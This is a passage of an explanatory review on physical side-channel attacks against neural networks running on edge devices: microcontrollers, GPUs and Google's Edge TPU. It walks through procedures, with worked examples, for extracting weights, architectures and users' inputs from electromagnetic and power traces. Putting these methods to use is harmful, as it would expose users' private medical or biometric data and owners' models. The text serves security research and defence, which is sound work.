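# Physically close attackers and the security of AI inference on edge devices

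## Who can get close to an edge device, and what they can measure

An edge device is a computer outside a guarded data centre, such as a camera, phone, vehicle or medical instrument, that runs a trained AI model itself. Engineers call this on-device inference, because the device processes its input without sending it to a server. The chip running the model draws a current and gives off a weak electromagnetic field, and both vary with what it is computing. Security researchers call such a by-product a side channel when it reveals something about the data or the program. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) dates the use of side channels against neural networks to 2018. Since then, researchers have recovered the design of networks, the numbers learned in training and the data people fed into the networks.

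*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) lists privacy, power, latency and throughput as reasons to move models out of the data centre. A hospital may be unwilling to send patient data to a distant server. A small device can use more energy transmitting raw data than processing some of it locally. A self-driving car cannot wait for a network, and some instruments produce more data than anyone can store. Language models now run on edge devices too. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of local models for medical diagnosis, legal analysis and mental health support, where the appeal is that prompts and answers stay on the device.

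Moving inference to an edge device also takes it out of a guarded room. Encryption only partly makes up for this, because the chip has to work with the unencrypted values at some point. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that a network may be encrypted in storage and authenticated at start-up and still expose its parameters while it runs. Attackers can also get in without going near a device. They cite Verkada, a security camera company whose weak passwords and network controls let hackers into 150,000 live customer cameras in 2021.

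Researchers have described several ways an attacker might get close to a device. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of the field, describes a hypothetical hospital employee who installs an electromagnetic probe on a portable ultrasound machine and measures the chip's emissions to steal the model. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues), presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes an attacker who poses as maintenance staff, walks along a corridor with a radio receiver in a backpack and records emissions from a graphics processor (GPU) through the office wall. The researchers built this equipment, and it worked up to six metres from consumer graphics cards. They also mention proposals to run AI inference in roadside lamp posts, which a passer-by could approach with less risk of being noticed. They did not test lamp-post equipment,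 so this scenario is a projection from their results.

### What a working chip gives off

A digital chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch moves a little electric charge. This draws current from the power supply, and the changing current produces a changing magnetic field around the wires that carry it. The number of transistors that switch depends on the data. For example, overwriting eight zeros with eight ones flips eight bits, while overwriting them with seven zeros and a one flips only one. The difference in current is tiny and masked by thousands of unrelated events, but it recurs every time the chip repeats the operation.

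A trace is one recording of a side channel over time while the device computes. Alhalawani and colleagues held a small magnetic probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a language model. One step of the computation lasted about 22.5 milliseconds and gave them 11.25 million samples, or 500 million a second. The outline of the program is visible to the eye in their recordings. A long block appears while the model reads the prompt, followed by a shorter block for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Inside one of the shorter blocks, they could make out the model's 16 main layers in sequence.

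Méndez Real and Salvador distinguish two ways of analyzing such recordings. Simple analysis looks for visible patterns in one or a few traces, which suits coarse facts such as the number of layers. Differential analysis applies statistics to many traces and can recover individual values, such as a single weight. How much an attacker can learn from a brief visit depends heavily on which method they need.

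What an attacker can measure also depends on distance. In the near field, close to the emitting chip, a probe picks up a strong and fairly clean signal that fades within millimetres or centimetres. In the far field, farther out, an antenna picks up radiated waves, which travel for metres but arrive weak and mixed with other transmissions. A common formula puts the boundary at R = 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the radiating object and λ is the wavelength. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a high-end graphics card with a chip 2.5 cm across and a clock running at 2,565 MHz, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 12 cm. The boundary is then 2 × 0.025² / 0.12 metres, or roughly one centimetre, from the chip.

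They note that the chip itself may not be what radiates, which matters because D is squared in the formula. If the radiating part were a 25 cm stretch of circuit board, the near-field boundary would move out to about one metre, and their antenna positions at 25 cm and 100 cm would both fall inside it. Because the exact physical regime is often uncertain, "far field" in this literature is best read as describing where the attacker stands and what equipment they use.

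### A short visit and a long preparation

The attacker who matters most for edge devices is the one-measurement attacker, someone who is close to the running device for at least one recording and may have prepared elsewhere beforehand. The definition requires only one recording near the device but allows extensive preparation, and it is easy to misjudge an attack by considering only the time near the device or only the preparation.

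Preparation usually takes the form of a profiling attack. The attacker obtains a copy of the victim's device; Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) describe an identical device in *Make Shuffling Great Again*. The attacker controls everything on the copy, so they can run known inputs, record a trace for each and label it with the correct answer. They use these labelled traces to learn how the signal relates to the secret, nowadays by training a neural network. They then go to the victim's device, record an unlabelled trace and use the trained network to predict the label.

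Alhalawani and colleagues follow this pattern. To prepare, they collected 120,750 traces of the model writing 50 words related to health and privacy, 2,415 traces per word. The traces contain only about 45 minutes of signal in total, although prompting the model and saving each recording takes far longer. Because the model's weights are public, they generated 2.68 million training examples for another stage of the attack in software, without taking measurements. During the visit, their attacker only places a probe and records, with no access to the victim's software, memory or network traffic.

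The imbalance is even greater in the work of Xiao and colleagues. They ran 115,000 inferences on their own five graphics cards to log memory activity, which a profiling program can do automatically. They also recorded the radio emissions of another 13,000 inferences. Recording an unknown network then took only 0.12 seconds on average, so a guard watching for people lingering near the equipment would have little to notice.

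Preparation has limits, though, because a profile is less accurate on devices that differ from the one on which the attacker built it. When Xiao and colleagues trained on one graphics card and tested on the same model of card, they labelled about 97.5% of the time steps with the correct layer type. On a different card of the same generation, the average was between 85% and 92%, and across generations it was 70.5%. Changing how the same network is laid out on the same chip can reduce accuracy more. In *Focus Session*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) put one image classifier onto a reconfigurable chip in four layouts and tried to tell from the emissions which of ten categories an image belonged to. Their profiles were right 35% to 40% of the time on the layout used for training, but only around 10% of the time on the others, about the same as guessing.

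In their Raspberry Pi experiment, Alhalawani and colleagues split a single collection of traces into training and test sets, fixed the processor's clock speed and used an electrical trigger to mark the right moment in each recording. They acknowledge that a real attacker would face differences between sessions and a shifting clock, and they propose remedies, such as profiling over several sessions. Until someone tests those remedies on a different board in a different place, the accuracy figures describe an attack under favourable conditions.

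An attacker can steal some secrets without going near the victim's device. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that companies commonly ship the identical model on every unit. Anyone who wants the weights of such a product can buy one and measure it at home for as long as they like. The extra time helps because weight extraction tends to need many traces. *Kraken* (Horvath and colleagues) reports needing on the order of 100,000 traces or more for a small network on a GPU built for edge devices. The attacker must get close to the victim's device when the secret exists only there, as with a patient's scan or a user's prompt, or when the model is on a machine that nobody outside can buy.

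### Levels of access

Oesch and colleagues propose four attacker profiles. An A1 attacker can choose inputs, including what a sensor picks up, and observe the outputs the device exposes by design. An A2 attacker controls software on the device, such as an application or the operating system. An A3 attacker has captured a device and can read its storage, use its debugging ports, measure its power use or emissions, and attempt a limited range of induced faults. An A4 attacker has a laboratory as well, and can strip the packaging from a chip and place needles on its internal wiring. The profiles are ordered roughly by increasing access, but an A3 attacker does not automatically control the device's protected software.

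Sorted by what a person physically has to do, the levels of access look slightly different.

| Access | What the attacker needs | What the attacker obtains | Nearest profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output only | A way to present inputs and read the answers | The answers the device gives by design | A1 |
| Antenna at a distance | A position within a few metres, possibly behind a wall | A weak, noisy far-field trace | None fits exactly |
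| Probe over the chip | Contact or near-contact with the circuit board | A strong near-field trace | A3, for the measurement alone |
| Tap on the power line | A change to the device's wiring | A trace of the current drawn | A3 |
| Device capture | Possession, for days or for good | Storage, debugging ports and any number of traces | A3, or A4 with a laboratory |

The second row shows a gap in the profiles. Someone with an antenna in a backpack can measure emissions, which Oesch and colleagues allow only for A3, but does not hold the device and may be unable to choose any inputs. This one-measurement attacker fits better in the older scheme of Isakov and colleagues, at the middle of its five levels. That level, the physical side channel, requires proximity to the device but no access to its circuit board. The attacker also has whatever they prepared at home.

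A near-field probe can require more access to the device than an antenna does. Alhalawani and colleagues placed their probe on the underside of a bare board, directly beneath the processor, and a finished product in a closed case would probably need opening first. Horvath and colleagues note that near-field work on powerful graphics cards can mean removing the heat sink, which risks overheating the card and shutting it down mid-attack. They therefore regard far-field attacks as stealthier and as requiring weaker assumptions about the attacker. Power measurement requires still more access. The threat model in *PermuteV* (2025), a design for a protected processor, puts electromagnetic attacks first because they need only a measuring device nearby, whereas power analysis requires physical changes to the target.

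An attack depends on whether the attacker can choose the device's inputs, as well as on how close they can get. In *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's Edge TPU chip, the attacker has physical access during inference, knows the network's layout and supplies chosen inputs. Méndez Real and Salvador class such an attacker as passive because they consider sending a query a normal, authorised action. That convention is reasonable for an attacker who owns the device, but it would mislead a reader who pictures a stranger in a corridor, who has to take whatever input arrives. Oesch and colleagues ask that every security claim include the attacker's budget: how many queries or traces, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices. Without those figures, "physical access" could describe an attacker who has a tenth of a second behind a wall or one who has the device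 on a workbench for a year.

### What there is to steal

In their review, Horváth and colleagues list three things an attacker may want from a deployed network: its architecture, its weights and the inputs it receives. For language models, it makes sense to add the outputs.

A network's architecture is the types, order and sizes of its layers. Its theft first harms the company that designed it, though perhaps only slightly, since many products use a published design with small changes. The theft matters more because it helps with other attacks. According to the same review, every known method of extracting weights through physical side channels either assumes the architecture or recovers it first. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker fool the model. Xiao and colleagues trained stand-in networks with the architectures they had recovered, then used them to make subtly altered images.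 These images deceived the victim's network 20 to 23 percentage points more often than images made with a mixture of common architectures. If the network steers a car, such an attack could harm people on the road.

Weights are the numbers set during training, which accounts for most of a model's cost. The owner loses that investment if a competitor copies the weights. If a developer adapted a public model by changing a small set of weights, a thief needs only that set. Theft also harms customers, because an altered input that fools the stolen copy will fool every other device running the same model. A thief needs no probe to steal models from the phone applications that Zhang and colleagues studied, because ordinary tools can unpack the application file and expose the model. Physical attacks on weights matter mainly where the maker has blocked these easier routes.

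Inputs belong to users, and sometimes to people who never agreed to be users, such as someone walking past a camera with face recognition. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who developed an attack on inputs to the Edge TPU, give biometric features and medical images as typical of what edge devices process. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) treat the user's interactions with the model as what needs protecting in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues argue that the input's category alone can be enough to harm someone, especially in combination with other records. For example, learning that a scan was classified as "tumour" is a serious breach even if no pixel of the scan leaks.

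Outputs were a minor concern when networks produced only a label or a score, although even a label can be sensitive if it is a diagnosis. Language models write text, often about the user, and the tokens they generate were the first target of Alhalawani and colleagues. When inputs or outputs leak, the user bears the loss. The device's maker decides how much protection to pay for but loses little directly.

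### Testing whether a trace leaks

A trace can show clear structure without revealing anything about the secret, so researchers usually run a statistical check called Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA) before building an attack or approving a defence. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) describes how it works for neural networks. The evaluator records one group of traces while the device repeatedly processes a fixed input, and another while it processes random inputs. If the emissions do not depend on the data, the two groups should look alike at every moment.

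The comparison uses Welch's t-test, applied separately to each time sample. With n traces in each group, the statistic is

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two groups. By convention the evaluator declares a leak when t goes above 4.5 or below −4.5. With many traces and no real difference, a single sample would cross that line by chance about 6.8 times in a million.

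Whether a device passes depends on the number of traces as well as the size of the leak. Suppose the signal has a standard deviation of 1 millivolt across traces, and the two group means differ by 0.05 millivolts. With 10,000 traces per group, t is about 3.5 and the device passes. With 20,000, t is 5 and it fails. A pass therefore means only that the evaluator found no difference in the means with that many traces, and an attacker who collects more may find one. The groups may also differ in ways other than the mean. Mikulec and colleagues compared the whole distribution of the signal on a protected network and found leaks at points in time that the t-test had missed.

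Long traces, by contrast, can produce false alarms. At 6.8 false alarms per million samples, a window of 11.25 million samples like the one from the Raspberry Pi would cross the threshold about 76 times with no leak. The usual rule, which counts one crossing anywhere as a leak, is therefore too lenient for recordings of that length. Alhalawani and colleagues have stronger evidence than the rule requires, because their statistic consistently exceeds 4.5 and they also identified words from the traces. A high t value alone shows only that something in the signal depends on the data. To find the value of a particular weight, an attacker needs a further method, such as correlation analysis, which tests guesses at that value against the recorded traces.

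## Reading weights from a microcontroller

A microcontroller is a small, cheap processor found in products such as fitness trackers and smart-home devices. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) showed that someone with a magnetic probe over such a chip could work out the weights of the neural network running on it and build a working copy. They adapted a method from attacks on encryption chips, and *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) counts them among the first to apply it to neural networks. All the weight-extraction attacks that Horváth and colleagues reviewed in 2024 use the same family of statistical methods.

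The attacker in *CSI NN* has legally acquired a device and wants to copy its model. The maker has blocked the debugging port and memory readout, so the attacker cannot download the program. They do not know the number or size of the network's layers, and they have no training data. They can send the device random inputs, whose values they know, and record one trace for each, but they do not interfere with the computation.

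Batina and colleagues developed the method on the ATmega328P, an 8-bit chip with a clean signal, and then moved to the ARM Cortex-M3, a 32-bit chip running at 84 MHz. They opened the chip's packaging to improve the signal, a step that requires a laboratory. They argue that the attack would also work on an unopened chip with a better antenna, but they did not test this in the study.

### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

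A network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights. The attacker knows the input x but not the weight w, and the chip has to store the product x·w. On these microcontrollers, the wires that carry data return to all zeros before each instruction. Putting a value on them therefore produces a signal roughly proportional to the value's Hamming weight, the number of 1-bits it contains. This gives the attacker a leakage model, a rule that predicts the measured signal from the values the chip handles.

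Correlation analysis uses the rule as follows:

1. Send the device many known inputs and record a trace for each.
2. Guess a value for the weight.
3. Multiply each input by the guess, to predict the product the chip would have stored.
4. Count the 1-bits in each predicted product.
5. Calculate how well these counts correlate with the measured signal.
6. Repeat for every candidate weight and keep the one with the highest correlation.

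The measure in step 5 is Pearson's correlation coefficient. With predictions p and measurements t, it is

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where p̄ and t̄ are the averages. The result does not change if every measurement is doubled or shifted by a constant, so the attacker does not need to know how many millivolts one bit is worth. They usually do not know exactly when the chip stores the product either, so they calculate r at every time sample and look for a peak.

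Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker sends the inputs 1, 2, 5 and 7. The chip computes 3, 6, 15 and 21, which in binary are 11, 110, 1111 and 10101. These contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 one-bits, and without noise the signal follows the same pattern. The attacker compares the signal with the pattern expected for each guessed weight.

| Guess | One-bits predicted for inputs 1, 2, 5, 7 | Correlation with the signal |
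|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Undefined, as the prediction never varies |

A guess of 5 predicts the wrong count for only one input. A guess of 6 predicts exactly the same counts as 3, because doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left and adds a zero, which leaves the number of ones unchanged. Collecting more traces of this product therefore cannot distinguish 3 from 6.

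The attacker can tell a weight of 3 from a weight of 6 by using the running total to which a neuron, the basic unit of a layer, adds its products. Suppose the total is 1 before each addition and the inputs are 1, 2, 5 and 7. A weight of 3 brings the total to 4, 7, 16 and 22, which contain 1, 3, 1 and 3 one-bits. A weight of 6 brings it to 7, 13, 31 and 43, which contain 3, 3, 5 and 4. Only one of these two sets of counts will match the trace when the chip stores the total.

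Noise determines how many traces the attacker needs. If it reduces the correlation of the correct guess from 1 to 0.1, a near miss like 5 would score about 0.09. The wrong guess would then score higher by chance about a quarter of the time with 1,000 traces, but almost never with 50,000.

Real weights are rarely small whole numbers. The networks in the first experiments stored them as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the scale and 23 fraction bits that hold the digits. Each weight therefore has about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns. Batina and colleagues reduced the search by assuming that each weight lay between −5 and 5 and trying values 0.01 apart. The 8-bit chip handles a 32-bit number as four bytes, so they could also attack one byte at a time with the same traces. *SCA Strikes Back*, their short retelling of the work, reports that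 about 200 traces were enough to identify the correct weight.

In one test, the attack estimated a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. An error of 0.0006 in a weight barely changes the network's behavior, whereas an encryption key with one wrong bit is useless. Batina and colleagues concluded that attacking a network can be easier than attacking a cipher.

### Rebuilding the network in order

After a neuron adds up its products, it passes the total through an activation function, a fixed nonlinear rule. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A microcontroller computes its neurons one at a time, and each neuron produces a row of similar peaks in the measured signal during the multiplications, then a different pattern during the activation function. Batina and colleagues could count neurons by eye because a layer of six produced six repeats of this sequence.

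The boundary between two layers is harder to see, because the last neuron of one layer looks much like the first neuron of the next. To find it, the researchers ran the correlation analysis twice on each neuron, once assuming that it received the network's inputs and once assuming that it received the outputs of neurons already recovered. The assumption that gave the higher correlation showed which layer the neuron belonged to.

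The researchers identified each activation function by how long it took to run. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds whatever the input. Softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities, took between 724 and 877 microseconds. Two S-shaped functions, sigmoid and tanh, averaged 189 and 185 microseconds, too close to tell apart by their averages, but their minimum times were 152 microseconds for sigmoid and 52 for tanh.

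The attack has to start at the first layer, where the attacker knows the inputs. With that layer's weights, they can calculate each neuron's weighted sum, identify the activation function from its timing and calculate the neuron's output. These outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the attacker can repeat the procedure there and in each later layer. They can reuse the same set of traces for every layer. However, the predictions for each layer depend on the weights recovered for all earlier layers, so mistakes can carry forward.

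### How good the copies were

The signal from the Cortex-M3 was noisier, and the attack needed about twice as many traces as on the 8-bit chip. The best-known result comes from a network that classifies handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each and about 279,000 weights. The original's accuracy on the test images was 98.16% and the copy's was 98.15%, a net difference of one image on the standard set of 10,000.

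The average error in the recovered weights was 0.0025. Rounding every weight to the nearest 0.01 would give the same average error, so this is the result to expect if the attack nearly always found the closest multiple of 0.01. Batina and colleagues do not make this comparison. An error of 0.0025 is trivial for a weight of 2 but serious for a weight of 0.005, so the accuracy of the copy is more informative than the average error.

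They also copied a smaller network that security laboratories could use to test encryption chips. The copy was 60.87% accurate, compared with 60.9% for the original. A third target, an image classifier, was closer to what product developers use. It was built with ARM's own software library and stored its weights as 8-bit numbers. It had three convolutional layers, each of which slides a small set of weights across the image. The original classifier was right 78.47% of the time and the copy 78.11%.

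Reading this classifier's weights took far more measurements. When Batina and colleagues targeted the product in the wide format in which the chip first stores it, the correct weight had a correlation of only about 0.1 and they needed around 50,000 traces. When they instead targeted the same product after the chip had converted it to 8 bits, the correlation rose to about 0.34 and they needed only 10,000 traces, a fifth as many.

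### Recovering an input from a single trace

The same researchers described the reverse attack in *Recovering the input of neural networks via single shot side-channel attacks* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019). The attacker already knows the network's architecture and weights, and wants the data someone else has put into it, such as a patient's medical record. The details are in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early version of the *CSI NN* paper.

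An attacker can extract a weight by combining thousands of traces because the weight stays the same from one run to the next. An input normally appears only once. As Horváth and colleagues point out, a security camera never sees exactly the same frame twice. The attacker therefore has only one trace of each input, but correlation analysis needs many measurements of the same secret.

In a fully connected first layer, every neuron multiplies the same input value by its own weight, and a microcontroller does these multiplications one at a time. If the layer has 200 neurons, one trace contains 200 multiplications of that input value, each by a different known weight. The attacker cuts the trace into 200 pieces and treats each as a separate trace.

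The earlier example also works in this direction. Suppose the secret input is 3 and the known weights of four neurons are 1, 2, 5 and 7. The products are again 3, 6, 15 and 21, with 2, 2, 4 and 3 one-bits, but now all four come from one recording. The attacker guesses the input, predicts the four counts and correlates them with the recording. For an image, they repeat this for each pixel, using different pieces of the same trace.

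Batina and colleagues needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input value reliably. They recommend the attack for networks with at least 40 neurons in the first hidden layer, a condition many networks meet.

This suits an attacker who can measure only once and has already extracted the weights from another unit of the same product. The recording must have little noise, because the attacker can't average repeated measurements when the input appears only once. Batina and colleagues averaged ten measurements to reduce the noise in one of their weight attacks on the Cortex-M3. The attacker must also locate each multiplication precisely, and any errors in the weights will distort the predictions.

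### What made the target easy

The Cortex-M3 ran at 84 MHz, so one clock cycle lasted about 12 nanoseconds. Batina and colleagues recorded one of their networks at 500 million samples a second, or about six samples per cycle. The chip did one multiplication at a time, so each product appeared separately in the trace. The signals overlap on a chip that does many multiplications at once, and later attacks on Nvidia's Jetson boards needed far more traces.

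The attack was also easier because the attacker supplied the inputs, a signal from the device marked the start and end of each computation, and the software had no defences such as the shuffling and masking that researchers have since built into small processors. One trace took slightly more than a second to collect with averaging, so 10,000 traces would take about three hours and 50,000 would take more than half a day. That is impractical for a visitor, so an attacker would need the device on a workbench to extract weights this way.

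In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of a Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz on a workbench and recovered every bit of one 32-bit weight, 1.43. In this profiling attack, they first recorded 50,000 traces with known random weights, then needed only 171 traces of the target for a 99% success rate.

The doubling problem from the worked example appeared in their results. Doubling or halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so the 1-bit counts remain very similar. After a coarse search, their six best candidates were the true weight, its negative, and the true weight divided by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Reliably eliminating the wrong candidates required a finer search and hundreds of traces.

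The experiment covers only the first weight of the first layer in a very small network, and Fillo and colleagues leave deeper layers to future work. They also used the same board for profiling and attack. The chip did its floating-point arithmetic in software, which takes many steps and gives the attacker several moments to measure.

### Whether the method reaches whole modern networks

The 2019 claims are most disputed for deeper layers. Batina and colleagues wrote that the attack scales linearly with network size and that they saw no limit on the number of layers. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, including Batina, disagree in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026). They write that, to their knowledge, no earlier attack had recovered all the layers of a trained model of realistic depth and complexity from an edge device. They say earlier work covered toy examples or at most the first two layers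 of larger networks. The 2019 digit reader presumably counts as a toy example.

The method was tested in simulation, with noise-free measurements for the attacker. Under those conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal the full key of AES, the standard encryption cipher. For an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, some of the recovered weights were still wrong after 150,000 traces.

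Rounding is one reason an attacker cannot always recover a weight exactly. The networks in the study use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. If a neuron's running total is 8, a change in the next product much smaller than that disappears when the chip rounds the sum. Two neighbouring guesses for the weight then give the same total, and the attacker cannot tell from the trace which is right.

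Another cause is that a trained network gradually discards detail. A classifier reduces thousands of different pictures to a few categories, so the values reaching its later layers vary less, and correlation depends on that variation. Qaiss and colleagues found that real photographs kept these values more varied than random inputs did. An attacker who has suitable images therefore does better than the 2019 attacker, who used random inputs.

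An attacker who only needs a working copy has a much easier task. For the same eight-layer classifier, 5,000 noise-free traces produced a copy as accurate as the original when the leakage model counted the bits that flip between one stored value and the next. When the leakage model instead counted the 1s in each value, as Batina and colleagues did, the attack took 20,000 traces. Even with the better leakage model, an 11-layer network required 20,000 traces, and 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in the number of layers. The trend rests on a few networks that also differ in design, but it casts doubt on whether the attack can work on networks of unlimited depth. Modest noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network to roughly 200,000.

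Researchers also disagree about how much early mistakes matter. Horváth and colleagues added random errors to the weights of several networks and found that some failed quickly. MobileNet, a design for small devices, needed a correlation above 0.9994 between the original and copied weights to stay above 77.8% accuracy. Qaiss and colleagues tracked the errors that an actual extraction produces and found that rounding and ReLU removed many of them. Their test is more realistic because extraction errors are not spread evenly like random noise, although it assumes ideal measurements.

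Many current microcontroller networks avoid floating-point numbers. The models in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026), for example, store most weights in 8 bits and one layer's weights in only 2. This leaves an attacker with 256 or even 4 candidates per weight instead of billions, which makes correlation attacks especially effective against such networks, according to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). Qaiss and colleagues agree that integer arithmetic may make extraction easier, but they did not test this. An attack can still require many traces when there are few candidates per weight. The 8-bit classifier of 2019 took 10,000 to 50,000 traces, while about 200 were enough to identify a 32-bit weight on the simpler chip.

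## Google's Edge TPU, attacked and then protected through training

Devices that run larger networks than a microcontroller can handle often contain an accelerator, a chip that does a network's multiplications in bulk. One example is Google's Edge Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which appears in Pixel phones and on the small Coral boards that Google sells to product developers. Google rates it at 4 trillion operations a second on about 2 watts. A developer trains a network elsewhere, converts its weights to 8-bit numbers and uses Google's compiler to turn it into a file the chip can execute.

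Google has not published the Edge TPU's internal design, its instruction set or how the compiler works, which should make a side-channel attack harder. The attacks on microcontrollers relied on knowing that the chip would store a particular product, and the attacker could count the neurons in the trace by eye. An outsider measuring an Edge TPU does not know the order of the operations, which values the chip handles together or how fast its clock runs.

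In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues at North Carolina State University showed that an attacker can recover a network's architecture without knowing the chip's inner workings. They ran their own networks on the chip, recorded the emissions and looked for the recordings that best matched the victim's. They didn't need to know how the chip worked because the same hardware produced both signals.

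They removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral development board and cooled it with an external fan while a motorised table moved a magnetic probe over a 10-by-10 grid of positions on the chip. A strong signal at 500 MHz suggested that this was the clock speed. At that speed, a 64-by-64 grid of multipliers, each performing one multiplication and one addition per cycle, would carry out 64 × 64 × 2 × 500 million = 4.1 trillion operations a second, which agrees with Google's figure. The researchers fixed the probe where the 500 MHz signal was strongest and set a pin on the board to signal the start of each inference.

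### Recovering one layer at a time

The attacker tries to find each layer's settings. For a convolutional layer, these are the number of filters (the sliding sets of weights), their size, how far they move at each step, how the layer treats the edges of the image, and which activation function follows. Kurian and colleagues listed the values that networks on the Edge TPU commonly use.

| Layer type | Options counted | Total |
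|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 9 filter counts × 6 sizes × 2 steps × 2 edge rules × 2 activation functions | 432 |
| Depthwise convolutional, a cheaper variant | 6 sizes × 2 steps × 2 edge rules × 2 activation functions | 48 |
| Pooling, which shrinks the image | 6 sizes × 2 steps × 2 edge rules × 2 types | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 sizes × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
| Any layer | | 5,528 |

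An ordinary profiling attack, which would learn all the signatures in advance, works badly here because a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues recorded two small networks with identical pooling layers. The pooling layer followed a convolutional layer with 8 filters in the first network and 32 in the second. The pooling layers looked very different in the traces because the second had four times as much data to process. The attacker would therefore need a separate signature for every combination of layers.

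If each layer has 10 options, a three-layer network can take 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 forms. An attacker who can settle each layer before moving to the next needs only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 comparisons. With 5,528 options per layer, there are about 31 million possible two-layer networks, but a layer-by-layer search needs only 11,056 comparisons. For a 28-layer network, the number of combinations has 105 digits, while the layer-by-layer search needs about 155,000 comparisons.

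The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Record the victim network's trace and discard the beginning, where the device converts the input to 8-bit numbers.
2. Build a network for each possible first layer, run it on the chip and record one trace.
3. Slide each of these signatures along the victim's trace and calculate the correlation at every position.
4. Keep the settings that give the highest correlation. The position of the match also shows where the layer starts.
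5. Build a new set of networks that all begin with the recovered layer and differ only in the next one, and search again.
6. Stop when no more than 5,000 samples of the victim's trace remain, since a layer usually takes up 6,000 to 10,000.

Step 3 uses the same coefficient as correlation analysis, but the attacker compares the shapes of two recordings and needs no leakage model. On MobileNet V1, an image classifier, the best match for the first layer was a convolution with 8 filters of size 3. Kurian and colleagues then fixed that layer in all their test networks. The search correctly identified the second layer as a depthwise convolution that began 72 samples after the first ended.

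The attack takes about three hours per layer, nearly all of it spent generating signatures. MobileNet V1, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest network in the study, with 242 layers, about a month. Kurian and colleagues suggest trying likely layers first, since, for example, a network rarely has two pooling layers in a row. The list of options omits filter counts such as 24 or 96, which are not powers of two but do occur in mobile networks. An attacker can add them, but this makes the search longer.

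The attacker does not need to spend those days beside the victim's device, because one trace of the victim's network is enough and the search can continue on another unit. According to NC State's announcement of the work, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, the technique should succeed if the attacker knows the type of device, can reach it while it runs the model and has a second device with the same specifications. This would suit an attacker who can take only one measurement but can open the case and place a probe on the chip.

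The threat model in *TPUXtract* lets the attacker run both the unknown network and their own networks on the same set-up. That removes the differences between units that made profiles less accurate in the graphics card experiments. The attacker can also feed the victim's network random inputs of known size, and does not need to see its outputs. The results are strong evidence about an attacker who has the device on a workbench, but weaker evidence about one who measures a stranger's device and does the matching at home.

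### What the 99.91% measures

Kurian and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99.91% in recovering the settings of 18 networks for classifying images, finding objects and estimating people's poses. For each network, they listed the recovered settings in order and counted the changes needed to turn that list into the correct one. They divided this count by the length of the correct list to get an error rate, then subtracted that rate from 100%.

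The attack recovered every setting correctly for 14 of the 18 networks. In MobileNet V2, it got one of 308 settings wrong, reading a fully connected layer of 965 neurons as having 963. The lowest accuracy was 99.4%, for the image classifier ResNet-50. Mistakes did not spread to later layers in these tests.

NC State reported that the technique could recreate a stolen model "with 99.91% accuracy", but that figure does not measure how often the copy gives the right answer. The attack does not recover any weights, which Kurian and colleagues list as a limitation, so a thief would still have to train the copy on their own data or extract the weights by another method.

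The score also leaves out some of the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the output of the layer just before them with the output of a much earlier one. The trace shows that a combining layer is present, but the layer's signal looks the same whichever earlier layer feeds it. Kurian and colleagues calculated their results on the assumption that the attacker would guess these connections correctly.

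The researchers found a way to identify the connections when a layer adds its two inputs together. If the attacker sets the weights of an earlier layer that feeds into it to zero, the addition handles mostly zeros and its signal shrinks. But this requires changing the victim's network, and the researchers left how to do that in practice, such as by inducing faults in the chip, to other work. When the layer places its inputs side by side instead, zeroing the weights made no visible difference. A wrong guess about the connections doesn't affect the recovery of later layers, but the attacker ends up with the correct layers and possibly the wrong connections between them.

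### Recovering images from the same chip

At a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, Pankner and colleagues from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented an attack targeting the images that the Edge TPU processes. They built a dedicated set-up to capture the chip's emissions at high resolution, then combined a profiling attack with a generative neural network, trained to produce images.

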